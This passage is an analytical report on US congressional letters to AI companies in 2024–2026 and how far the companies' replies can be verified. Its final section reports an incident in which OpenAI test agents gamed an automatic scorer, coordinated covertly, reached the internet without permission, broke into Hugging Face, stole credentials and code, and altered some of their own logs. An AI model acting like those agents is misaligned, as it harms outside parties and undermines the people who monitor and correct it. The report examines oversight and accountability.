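The companies gave weaker answers to the two more exacting questions. None of the six gave an engagement rate for its 2024 campaigns. Google gave view counts for its election information panels in 2020 and 2022, before the accord existed. None of the five companies with platforms said yes or no to the common database, although TikTok wrote that it would welcome joining further initiatives.

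Microsoft came closest to explaining why a platform might refuse. Companies already share hashes, digital fingerprints that let one service recognise a file another has flagged, for child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Microsoft pointed out that this sharing depends on clear, common definitions of harmful content. A fake video of a candidate is harder to classify because the same video may be deceptive in one post and satirical in another. The objection is reasonable, but Microsoft could have said no directly and given this as its reason.

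### Warner's verdict

On 7 August Warner credited many of the companies with having clear policies and testing their products before release. But he found a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He was disappointed that few companies gave users clear ways to report impersonation and have it addressed. He also criticised the lack of standard ways to share information, and saw little sustained work with local media and election officials. His press release includes no reaction from the companies.

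The six replies support Warner's complaint about information sharing, given how the platforms handled the database question. His complaint about local work is a little harsh on Microsoft, which had taken part in an election exercise in Arizona, and on X, which had run webinars for state election directors and promised them a direct way to report violations.

### What the later assessment could verify

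The companies had two more chances to report. The accord's website published progress updates in September 2024, and in December the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for further information, of which twelve answered. By the center's count, 85 per cent of companies had given Warner some information, while fewer than half used either of the other two opportunities. Warner's position as a senator probably helped him get replies, though he also wrote before the election, when the companies had more reason to look responsive.

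In February 2025 the Brennan Center rated each company on each commitment and took the best rating from the three rounds. It accepted every claim as true and, according to its appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), used no outside information to verify what the companies wrote. The ratings therefore measure how fully companies reported and cannot establish whether they kept their promises.

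The lowest rating is labeled "Commitment not met or no information provided", which makes it easy to mistake missing information for a broken commitment. About two-thirds of those ratings went to companies that had sent no report in that round, and the rest went to companies that had left a commitment out of their report. Anthropic got the lowest rating for public education because its reply to Warner didn't address the subject. It may have done nothing, or it may have done something without mentioning it.

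The top ratings call for just as much care. The center's detailed scores (Brennan Center, 2025) show that Google met all eight commitments. The main analysis praised Google's reply to Warner as a strong example of reporting, partly for a €25 million contribution to the Global Fact Check Fund. But Isakowitz wrote that the €25 million went to a different body, the European Media & Information Fund, and that 70 projects in 24 countries had received funding since that contribution. Google therefore almost certainly made it before the pledge. The money may well have done good, but it is poor evidence that Google acted on a promise it made in February 2024.

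Outsiders could have tested some of the claims in the detailed scores. ElevenLabs, for example, told Warner that it blocked users from generating certain voices, including those of active political candidates. Any customer could have checked this by trying to clone a candidate's voice and publishing the result. The Brennan Center did not include such tests in its method, and it recommended that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

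The election results also don't show whether the safeguards worked. The Brennan Center noted a lack of direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. But Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta argued in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (2025) that the data were too limited for firm conclusions about AI's role. The safeguards may have worked, or people who wanted to deceive voters may have found cheaper ways to do it.

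### What a follow-up letter adds

Warner wrote to technology companies about elections again in March 2026, before the US midterms. This time he recommended measures, and called the industry's voluntary efforts "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*, the measures included publicly accessible databases of synthetic media that broke platforms' rules, which is close to the request the platforms had sidestepped two years earlier. In June 2026, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections and to publish regular transparency reports.

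A follow-up letter turns a joint promise into separate accounts, each with an executive's name on it. Outsiders could not tell from the Munich text which signatories were active, but they could compare the replies question by question and see what each company had avoided. The companies had never agreed on metrics, but Warner could have chosen one himself. He might have asked how many reports of faked candidates each platform had received since 16 February, and how many it had acted on within a day. Each company would then have had to give a number or leave an obvious gap.

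## Identical Senate letters to many AI companies, 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Warner asked companies about one pledge and published the replies. Between September 2025 and July 2026, senators sent six more sets of letters about AI safeguards, asking several companies the same questions in each set. These 43 letters covered subjects from teenage suicide to Chinese espionage. The senators announced their questions publicly, but the answers are much harder to find.

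Cassidy (2025), the Republican chairman of the Senate health committee, began with six questions about children's safety, in letters that Josh Hawley also signed. Hassan and Hawley (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, then asked companies how they keep fraudsters from using their models. That same month, a bipartisan group asked companies to promise to publish more about safety, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), from Senator Britt's office.

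In March 2026, Warner and five other Democrats asked about military use, as Warner's office announced in *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026). In April, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, wrote about Chinese spying. Banks's office included the full text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The last set of letters, from the Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, concerned older users. Kelly's office listed the recipients in *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*.

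| Subject and signatories | Date | Recipients | Numbered questions | Deadline | Public reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety: Cassidy, Hawley | 30 September 2025 | 4: OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent), Character.AI | 6 | 15 October 2025 | Unknown |
| Fraud: Hassan, Hawley | 11 December 2025 | 7: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Perplexity | 16 | 14 January 2026 | None found |
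| Safety disclosures: Schatz, Britt, Lankford, Coons | December 2025, announced on the 16th | 8: OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Luka, Character.AI, xAI | 11 requested commitments | 8 January 2026 | Unknown |
| Military use: Warner, Coons, Gillibrand, Kaine, Kelly, Slotkin | 25 March 2026 | 6: xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft AI | 9 | 3 April 2026 | Unknown |
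| Chinese espionage: Grassley, Banks | 29 April 2026 | 9: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | 9 | 26 May 2026 | None found |
| Older users: Gillibrand, Kelly | 29 July 2026 | 9: OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity, X, Meta, Luka, Character.AI | 6, with 25 sub-questions | 31 August 2026 | Unknown |

"None found" means a web search found no reply, though the company may have replied privately. "Unknown" means there is no evidence either way. The table does not show that any company ignored a letter.

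The lists of recipients for the first two sets of letters come from Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025) and MLex's *US Sens. Hawley, Hassan urge AI companies to detail scam-prevention efforts* (2025). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave 20 May as the deadline for the espionage letters, but the text on Banks's website gives 26 May.

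OpenAI and Google received all six letters. The letters to OpenAI contained 57 numbered questions or requests over ten months, not counting sub-questions. A company that gets so many letters has a reason to write standard paragraphs and reuse them.

Only the letters on child safety and espionage had a committee chair's signature, so the federal false-statements law is most likely to cover the replies to those two sets, although neither letter named a formal committee inquiry. Gillibrand and Kelly cited the Aging Committee's jurisdiction, but Gillibrand was its ranking member, not its chair. Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, sent copies of the fraud letter to the committee's chairman and vice chairman, who did not sign it.

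### Schatz and Britt ask for promises

Most letters in the table ask what companies already do, but Schatz and Britt wanted a commitment. They called model and system cards the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels" for AI models and complained that companies published them inconsistently.

According to NBC News Clone's unofficial copy of the NBC News report *Senators ask AI companies to commit to safety disclosures, citing teen suicides*, the senators asked for 11 commitments. The copy names three of them.

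- **Research into chatbots' long-term psychological effects.** This invites a promise, and a company could keep it with one small study that it never publishes. A checkable version would include a date for publishing the results.
- **Disclosure of whether the company uses chatbot data for targeted advertising.** This invites a promise that the company can keep at once with a yes or no. The answer needs a date, because business plans change. On 16 January 2026, eight days after the senators' deadline, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. Ed Markey, another Democratic senator, then wrote to seven companies about chatbot advertising, according to Senator Markey's office's *Urges transparency from OpenAI on its announcement* (2026). OpenAI's announcement doesn't establish that it uses conversations to target the ads.
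- **Work with outside experts on safety evaluations.** This is also a promise, but one phone call to a professor might satisfy it. The senators could have asked for the experts' names and how long they would have with each model.

In the letter included in *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies To Commit To Timely, Consistent Safety*, from Senator Schatz's office, the senators also explain what they thought was wrong with existing disclosures. Each complaint suggests a promise that would fix it, and some of these promises would be easy to check.

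One complaint was that companies may release a model before publishing its card. A company could promise to release both on the same day. Few safety promises would be easier to check, because anyone could compare the two dates without technical skill or help from the company. However, the dates would not show whether the card was any good.

The senators also noticed that companies could get around such a promise, because developers decide for themselves which releases are major, sometimes without explaining why. To close this loophole, the senators would need the company to describe its rule, such as "any model trained with more computing power than the last one".

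Another complaint was that cards may not reflect what companies learn after release, including changes to user safeguards. Readers can check a promise to update the cards if the company keeps dated old versions online. Otherwise, they would need to have saved a copy themselves.

The lack of standardization is harder to fix by letter because a company can promise to follow a common format but cannot create one alone. The senators also asked companies to keep the promises many of them had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul or in support of a G7 code of conduct. A company could answer by pointing to documents it had already published, but that would add little unless it explained which promises it had kept.

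Reporters asked the eight companies for comment. According to NBC, Anthropic and Meta pointed to their transparency websites, and Microsoft declined to comment. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, said it was reviewing the letter and looked forward to engaging with the senators. The other four did not immediately respond.

None of this counts as a formal reply. The reporters wanted a comment for that day's story, while the companies had until 8 January to answer the senators. Microsoft could have refused to comment to NBC and later sent Schatz a long reply. But a link to a transparency page was a poor response even to the press, because the senators had complained that companies' public disclosures were inconsistent and sometimes late.

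### Grassley and Banks ask about spies

Grassley and Banks worried that China might obtain American models through company employees as well as through hacking. They noted that a jury had convicted a former Google employee, a Chinese national, of stealing information about Google's AI development. They wrote that stolen weights, unlike stolen plans, would give the thief a finished product.

| Question, in brief | What it invites | What would test the answer |
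|---|---|---|
| 1. How does the company vet staff and monitor those with sensitive access? | Description | Written procedures and a sample of cases |
| 2. What insider weaknesses do frontier companies share, and what should they do? | Opinion | Comparison with the other eight replies |
| 3. Does the company believe it can secure its weights against China? If not, what does it need? | Yes or no, then a description | An attempted theft by a skilled team working for an auditor |
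| 4. How many people have privileged access to weights or related assets, and how has this changed? | Number | Access records |
| 5. How many Chinese nationals does it employ, and how many have such access? | Number | Personnel and access records |
| 6. Which roles are closed to Chinese nationals, and how does it protect the most sensitive ones? | Description | Written access rules and a sample of cases |
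| 7. What is its policy on telling the government if a foreign actor takes its weights? | Description or document | The dated policy |
| 8. What is its policy if its own model tries to take weights or threatens national security? | Description or document | The dated policy |
| 9. What help does it want from Congress? | Opinion | Nothing |

None of the questions calls for a promise or a document, so a company could describe its notification policy in two sentences of its own without providing the policy itself.

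The word "believe" makes Question 3 easier to answer than it looks. A company that answered yes would be reporting its own confidence, and it would be hard to prove that its executives felt less sure than they claimed. "Robustly" is also vague. The senators could have asked when outsiders last tested whether they could steal the weights, who those outsiders were, and how far they got. A company could answer that without revealing technical details.

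The two numerical questions are better, but their terms are vague. Suppose a company has 40 engineers who can copy its weights. Another 300 employees can run programs on the machines that store the weights, and 1,500 more can use an unreleased model through an internal website. The company's answer to question 4 could be 40, 340 or 1,840, depending on what it counts as "direct or indirect privileged access" and "weight-adjacent assets". If nine companies each use a different definition, a senator who compares their totals will learn very little about whose weights are safer.

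Identical wording also makes some answers less useful. Axios reported that the letter to Amazon asked how many Chinese nationals the company employed. Amazon's total would include warehouse workers with no access to its models. The number with access to model weights is more relevant, but it still doesn't measure security. A company with five Chinese nationals on a closely monitored team may be much safer than one that bars them and gives 2,000 other employees unmonitored access to the weights.

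Questions 7 and 8 are the best in the letter. The senators asked any company without a policy on notifying the government to "state so and explain why", which makes it harder to answer with general remarks about working closely with the authorities. They also asked about suspected cases, so a company that waits for certainty before notifying the government would have to admit it.

In Question 8 of their April letter, Grassley and Banks asked what a company would do if one of its agents acted against its operator's intent in a way that threatened national security. Less than three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in may not have met the letter's national security condition, but a policy dated May would have shown how OpenAI had planned, before the incident, to handle a rogue agent. Learning that OpenAI had no such policy would also have been useful.

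### Requests for figures and contracts

Hassan and Hawley asked for far more numbers than Grassley and Banks did. They wanted annual data for each model on how often the company's tools detected fraud, how often outsiders reported it and how many accounts the company suspended. They also asked how much the company spent on preventing scams and how many people it employed for that work. According to FBI figures that Hassan and Hawley cited, reported losses to suspected scams and other cybercrime rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024.

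If suspensions doubled in a year, the company might have improved its detection or attracted twice as many criminals, and the number of suspensions per staff member wouldn't show which.

The senators also asked how many outputs had broken a company's fraud rules. A company cannot count these exactly, because it knows only about the violations it has found, but it could estimate the total. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and found three that helped a fraudster, the company could infer that about 300,000 in every billion did. An estimate based on three cases is imprecise, so the company would have to report the sample size and how it chose the conversations. The senators might have got a better answer by asking for an estimate and its method.

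Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published the questions on older users, which begin with another large request for data. The senators asked whether the company tracks users' ages and, if so, for the number and percentage of users in seven age groups for each of three years, or 42 figures in all. A company that doesn't track ages can answer "no" and provide no figures. Gillibrand and Kelly used the same form of question for deaths, hospitalizations and financial losses. Answering "no" to those questions would show that the company doesn't count the harms it tells the public it is reducing.

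The senators were more careful about which products the answers should cover. They took their definition of an AI companion from a 2025 Federal Trade Commission order, so a company could not leave out its general-purpose chatbot just because the chatbot wasn't marketed as a companion.

Warner's questions about military use were less open-ended than those in his 2024 election letter. He and his colleagues asked for the results of certain tests and twice asked for documents to support an answer. They also asked a yes-or-no question about whether contracts required a person "on the loop" for autonomous use of force, meaning someone who watches the system and can step in.

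The senators wasted their sixth question by asking under what circumstances a company would go along with unlawful uses of its product by the Department of Defense. No company's lawyer will approve a list of such circumstances. Their eighth question was more useful. They asked when a company would tell Congress about unlawful use and whether its contract limited its freedom to do so, and they requested proof of any such limit. If a contract did contain one, Congress could not count on the company to report a problem, even if its executives were willing.

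### When the answers have to be secret

Some of these questions can't be answered safely in public. A truthful reply to Grassley and Banks might admit that a company cannot protect its weights and explain why, which would help the spies the senators were worried about. Even a number can be harmful. If a company reveals that only twelve people can copy its weights, a foreign intelligence service learns how few people it needs to identify. If the company adds that two of them are Chinese nationals, their colleagues could probably guess who they are, and so could the Chinese government. The senators warned that China pressures people with family ties there.

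Answers about military use can also be classified, which legally restricts them to people with a security clearance. Warner and his colleagues asked which models the Department of Defense could use and on which systems, and offered to receive details by classified courier. The public would not know about a reply sent this way unless someone mentioned it.

Classification can also make an honest attestation less reliable. Warner's seventh question concerned engineers whom companies station with the military, some of whom have clearances that their bosses lack. If such an engineer sees misuse, the rules may forbid telling the chief executive. The executive could then sign a sincere letter stating that the company knows of no misuse, even though an employee knows of a case. The senators asked how cleared staff could alert leaders who lack clearance, and requested documents proving that a channel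 for doing so existed.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of fraud detection would help fraudsters evade it and might be useful to competitors. When Senator Hawley demanded chatbot documents from five companies in September 2025, he offered a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

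Axios reported in its article on the espionage letters that Congress had also stepped up its oversight with classified briefings from leading AI companies. A senator who got a full answer in a briefing may see no need to press for a written one.

The main problem with secrecy is that the public can't contradict the company. If a company publicly claims that everyone with access to its model weights passes a background check, a former employee who knows this is false can tell a reporter. An outside security expert can point out that the measures wouldn't stop a competent attacker. Neither can do so if only the senators see the answer. Voters also can't tell whether the senators got a thorough answer or accepted one with no substance, and a company can hide an answer because it is embarrassing, even if publishing it would be safe.

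A committee could avoid much of this by splitting the reply in two. In August 2026 Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published a letter asking the administration how it limits access to advanced AI models. The senators requested an "unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary". Companies could answer in the same way. The committee could then publish a short account of all nine replies:

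- which companies answered, on what dates, and which questions each refused
- how many have a written policy on notifying the government of a theft
- the range of staff numbers with access to weights, without matching them to companies
- whether committee staff read the policies themselves or relied on the companies' descriptions
- when the companies must update their answers.

The committee would need to decide question by question whether publishing a total would reveal too much. If it reported that all nine companies doubted they could protect their weights, it would expose every one of them. If it reported that eight had a notification policy, those eight could each say so, which would identify the ninth. That might be a good result for a missing policy, which is embarrassing but not much use to a spy, but it would be a bad one for a weakness in a data centre.

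Companies have much less reason to keep their answers about consumer safety secret. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, joined other organisations in asking AI toy companies to publish the reports they sent to the Senate. The companies that received letters from Cassidy or Gillibrand could also publish most of their answers. They might reasonably hold back the exact signs that trigger a fraud alert, but they have no obvious security reason to hide whether they test a chatbot after release.

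### Publicity or pressure?

It is easy to be cynical about these letters, because a senator can send nine with little more effort than one, and the announcement makes news before any company has answered. NBC and Axios both presented their stories on the letters as exclusives. A search for replies in two cases found none, though the deadlines had passed. If senators never publish the answers or name the companies that didn't reply, a company loses little by sending a vague answer. Warner published the answers and named the silent companies in 2024, which is the main reason his election letter was more useful than its questions would suggest.

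A letter to one company can bring faster pressure. OpenAI answered Representative Greg Casar about its security incidents on 31 August 2026. Two days later, Casar's office (2026) published a response that called the answer insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released its logs. Responding this way to nine replies at once is harder, but a Senate office could at least publish a list of the questions each company skipped.

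But some senators did follow up. In April 2026 Hassan sent questions about scams to four voice-cloning companies, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). PBS's *As losses from scams surge, Congress asks telecoms to do more* reports that she wrote to AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile in May. David Schweikert, the committee's Republican chairman, also signed that time, though in December he had only received a copy. The inquiry was more than publicity, since it grew and gained the support of someone with more formal power. It is unclear whether the AI companies' answers had anything to do with this.

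On 14 May, Senator Banks's office (2026) also published questions about which incidents AI companies should have to report to the government, including the theft of weights. Banks probably had few of the companies' replies to the espionage letters when he wrote these questions, because the deadline was still twelve days away. By August, after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, Senator Banks's office (2026) had released further questions about how well companies protect models they have not disclosed.

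The order of events also makes it hard to credit the letters with new laws. Kelly introduced a bill on AI and older Americans in June 2026, then another on chatbots, before writing to the companies in July. The replies could help Kelly argue for the bills, but they could not have inspired them. Schatz and Ted Cruz introduced a bill on children's use of chatbots, which Schatz's office described in *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*. The bill overlaps with what Schatz and Britt wrote about, but that doesn't show that any company's answer shaped it.

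Companies may have made a few changes in response to senators' letters. In April 2023 Senator Warner urged AI companies to take security more seriously and to document their systems' limits. In July several of them made voluntary commitments, and the following month Warner's office published letters in which he wrote that these "memorialize many" of the commitments he had sought in April. The two texts may match, but the White House had announced the commitments, and its involvement is a more obvious explanation for them than a senator's letter.

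OpenAI's protections for teenagers are a clearer case of safeguards announced before the senators asked about them. Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025) reported that on 16 September 2025, before a Senate hearing on chatbots, OpenAI announced that it was developing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and using technology to estimate or verify age. Cassidy and Hawley did not ask OpenAI about age verification until two weeks later. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* noted that OpenAI had unveiled safety features for teenagers after a family sued it, and that companies might be trying to ward off regulation. The hearing and the lawsuit could each have hurried OpenAI, but Cassidy's letter could not have prompted the announcement.

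Character.AI received Cassidy and Hawley's letter at the end of September and announced in October that it would ban people under 18 from its open-ended chatbot. The change was large and costly, and it addressed the senators' subject. But the company was also facing a lawsuit from a Florida mother whose son had died by suicide, and it denied the allegations. Also in October, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI chatbots for minors altogether. A company has good reason to take a lawsuit and a bill more seriously than a letter that asks six questions and carries no penalty. The letter may have added a little pressure, but there is no evidence that it did more.

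The Schatz and Britt letter would be easier to test. A researcher could measure how long each recipient took to publish a card after releasing a model, before and after January 2026, and do the same for developers that received no letter. Suppose the average delay fell from 20 days to 5 among recipients and from 20 to 18 among the others. The letter might then explain some of the 13-day difference between the two drops. But California had also passed an AI transparency law in September 2025, and five of the eight recipients had signed at least part of a European code, so either could be the cause instead. An internal email with instructions to publish on time "because of the Schatz letter" would be better evidence than these averages, and a committee could ask for it.

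## The Hugging Face breach: OpenAI's account, outside investigators and Senate questions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that can act by itself, for example by running programs or browsing the web. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. Lawmakers sent OpenAI several letters about the breach. Unlike the senators who wrote about fraud or older users, these lawmakers could soon compare the company's answers with two detailed reports on the breach.

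OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to see the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Without any human telling them to, they found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They took login credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code.

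### The reports, the letters and the hearing

OpenAI published its account of the breach on 26 August 2026 in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which summarises a longer technical report from the same day.

The main outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also came out that day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

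OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledged that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident.

METR's investigation did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report, which METR did not see before publication. It also did not cover the agents' behaviour during training in May and June, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's planned fixes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), adds that the team did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

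Three senators wrote to OpenAI two weeks later. Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He asked OpenAI to answer 16 questions and provide documents about the breach and its policies by 1 October (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported that he also wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, sent seven questions, with answers due on 24 September.

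ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models' safety and risks.

Hawley's letter carries the most legal weight of the three. Hawley chairs a subcommittee and named an investigation in the letter, so the federal false-statements law probably covers any reply. The law very probably does not cover a reply to Blumenthal, who signed alone.

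Hawley's subcommittee then held a hearing on 30 September called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) shows five witnesses being sworn in, none of them from OpenAI. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) describes the testimony of one witness, METR's president, Chris Painter.

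| Fact | First detailed source | Independent confirmation | Dispute or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff first saw warning signs | OpenAI: late May | None. METR could not investigate May | Outside researchers suggest that OpenAI also knew by June about a public website its agents were using |
| Why testing resumed | OpenAI: it had made repairs and did not yet understand the wider problem | None | Hawley called the decision reckless |
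| How many agents took part | METR: about 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack | None. Painter repeated METR's own figures | Reports differ on how many agents OpenAI launched in total |
| What changed afterwards | OpenAI: a training pause, more monitoring and new rules for stopping tests | None | Blumenthal objected that OpenAI's next model was harder to monitor |

### When staff first saw warning signs

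At first, lawmakers were mainly concerned that OpenAI had missed the attack while it was happening. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and Democratic ranking member of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

OpenAI's own documents showed that the warnings had started much earlier. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

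- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of internet access that the company had not allowed.
- On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after a second alert, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline.
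- On 7 July testing resumed.
- On 19 July a third alert started the investigation that connected OpenAI to the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI described its own responsibility slightly differently in its two documents. It wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report that they "could have". "Should" is close to admitting a mistake, while "could" only means that an earlier response was possible. A lawmaker could have asked which version the company stood by.

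OpenAI also wrote that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board, although its responders had identified one eight days earlier. Both statements can be true if the information never reached the leaders. In that case, the monitoring tool worked but people mishandled the alert.

There may have been another warning in June. Blumenthal wrote that outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Neither August report had covered this. The blogger Simon Willison noted in a timeline of the posts that they stopped on 22 June, "presumably because OpenAI shut them down", before a last burst on 1 and 2 July. The researchers also suggest that OpenAI knew about the site by June. This is plausible, but the dates alone don't establish it, since agents also stop when their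 tasks end.

### Why testing resumed

OpenAI says it restarted the tests after blocking the known security hole, removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the affected service. It says it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant. No outsider has confirmed this explanation, because METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's decisions.

Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected the agents' behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that the evidence for this charge comes from OpenAI itself. The dates are not in dispute, but whether "reckless" is fair depends on what the people who approved the restart knew. The word fits if they knew that agents in separate tests were working together to get around the controls. If they thought they had fixed an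 ordinary security hole, they made a bad mistake, but "reckless" may be too strong.

In his second letter to OpenAI, on 2 September, Representative Greg Casar wrote that the company had allowed evaluations to continue after both alerts. His statement is accurate about 27 June but slightly imprecise about 5 July, when OpenAI interrupted its tests for about two days.

OpenAI did not name the person who approved the restart. It later promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the old rules were unclear. The on-call advice of 27 June, the incident file from 5 July and the approval of 7 July would probably settle most of the question. Hawley's request for internal communications seems broad enough to include all three.

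### How many agents took part

OpenAI's early statements gave lawmakers the impression that the breach was much smaller than it was. In a letter of 10 August, published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), House Democrats still referred to "the AI agent" in the singular. METR then reported that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

Casar repeated these figures in his second letter, and Painter gave them to the Senate under oath, but neither is independent confirmation, because all the figures come from METR's analysis of data that OpenAI supplied. METR warned that a small fraction of the activity was missing from its data and that it had relied heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI failed to preserve about 10 per cent of the agent logs. The true numbers could therefore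 be somewhat higher.

The total number of agents in the test is less clear. Liu reported Painter's figure as about 10,000, while METR's report refers to "tens of thousands". The two figures may cover different sets of tests, and the difference doesn't affect the estimate of 700 attackers.

The sources also differ on why the agents carried out the breach. OpenAI wrote that looking up solutions was a primary driver. METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The two explanations overlap, since OpenAI also described agents that already had an answer but kept going because they wrongly expected the scorer to reject it.

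METR found that agents had tampered with some of their own records, but lawmakers made this sound more like an effort to deceive OpenAI's staff than the evidence supports. Casar wrote that agents tried to alter logs to avoid detection. According to Greenblatt, the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and were mainly trying to get past the scorer. A false record can still mislead a human investigator, whatever the agent's reason for making it.

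### What changed afterwards

Almost all the information about what OpenAI changed comes from the company itself. OpenAI says it stopped all work with the internal model that drove most of the attack and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold when it published its report.

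OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, known as chain of thought, to more of its training and tests. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that one of the most serious alerts is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This is one of the easiest claims in OpenAI's account to check. An auditor with the alert logs could see how long staff took on each serious alert and how often they paused a test. But OpenAI could change the rule without telling anyone outside the company.

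OpenAI's claim about its monitoring is harder to assess. The company wrote that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used lessons from the breach to improve its monitoring of the same kinds of behaviour. A better test would be whether the system catches behaviour its designers haven't seen before.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. Blumenthal asked why the company had released it only weeks after the breach. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in ways they could not fully understand. He said the problem had no reliable technical solution yet. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it monitors more of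 its work, but the new safeguard depends on humans or other models being able to follow a model's reasoning.

### OpenAI points to its report

OpenAI first responded publicly to Hawley and Van Hollen with a short statement to reporters. Spokesperson Nate Evans called the breach an important moment for AI safety and said that OpenAI had "published a detailed report on what happened". ABC News presented this as the response to both senators, although they had asked for different things. The statement, as quoted, did not address Van Hollen's request for access.

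It was a weak reply to Hawley, because he had already read the report and found it incomplete. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and that the outside investigators had seen too little. METR's assurance about redactions covers only its own report, so it doesn't address his complaint about OpenAI's.

A search of coverage up to 1 October, the day of the deadline, found no answer to Hawley's 16 questions and no Senate subpoena. OpenAI may have replied later or in private. It is also unclear whether Blumenthal got an answer.

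The House received a formal reply, though it took much the same approach. According to Representative Casar's office, in response to the 23 questions from Casar and his colleagues, OpenAI referred them to its blog post, a conference presentation, METR's investigation and technical reports by two other companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) noted that the company had already described that work publicly.

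Referring legislators to a report can be a good answer. In its documents, OpenAI gave the House members most of the timeline they had asked for and explained that two kinds of model took part, though one was an internal model without a public name. Repeating this in a letter would have added nothing.

But Casar listed nine matters that he considered unanswered. Several called for a number, a date or a name:

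- how often OpenAI's models had got onto the internet without permission
- how the company had classified the models under its safety framework, when, and who decided
- how many times in the past year an internal model had gone beyond its permitted limits
- whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the breach.

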